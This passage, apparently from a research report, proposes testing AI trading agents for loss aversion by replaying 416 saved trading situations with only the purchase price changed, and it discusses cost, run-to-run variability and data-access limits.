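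As in the simulated markets, the way to test for loss aversion is to repeat the same decision, changing only the purchase price and the resulting profit or loss that the agent sees. None of these five accounts reports such a test.

Barton and colleagues have already saved 416 trading situations from their second fleet and replayed them with several models. Replaying the whole set cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. Running every situation twice, once with the purchase price above the current price and once below it, would cost only about $17 and $407, respectively.

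In practice, the researchers would need to run each version many times, because a single changed answer could easily be due to chance. When Barton and colleagues repeated situations three times without changing anything, and required the models to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of trade in 35 per cent of the situations and the two Qwen3.7 models in at least 90 per cent.

For now, outsiders can't run this test on the second fleet, because its raw logs contain information that identifies users and the laboratory publishes only summaries. They could approximate it with Alpha Arena by editing the published account data and writing their own system prompt. A broker with thousands of customers' agents could also run the test if customers agreed to share what their agents saw before each decision.
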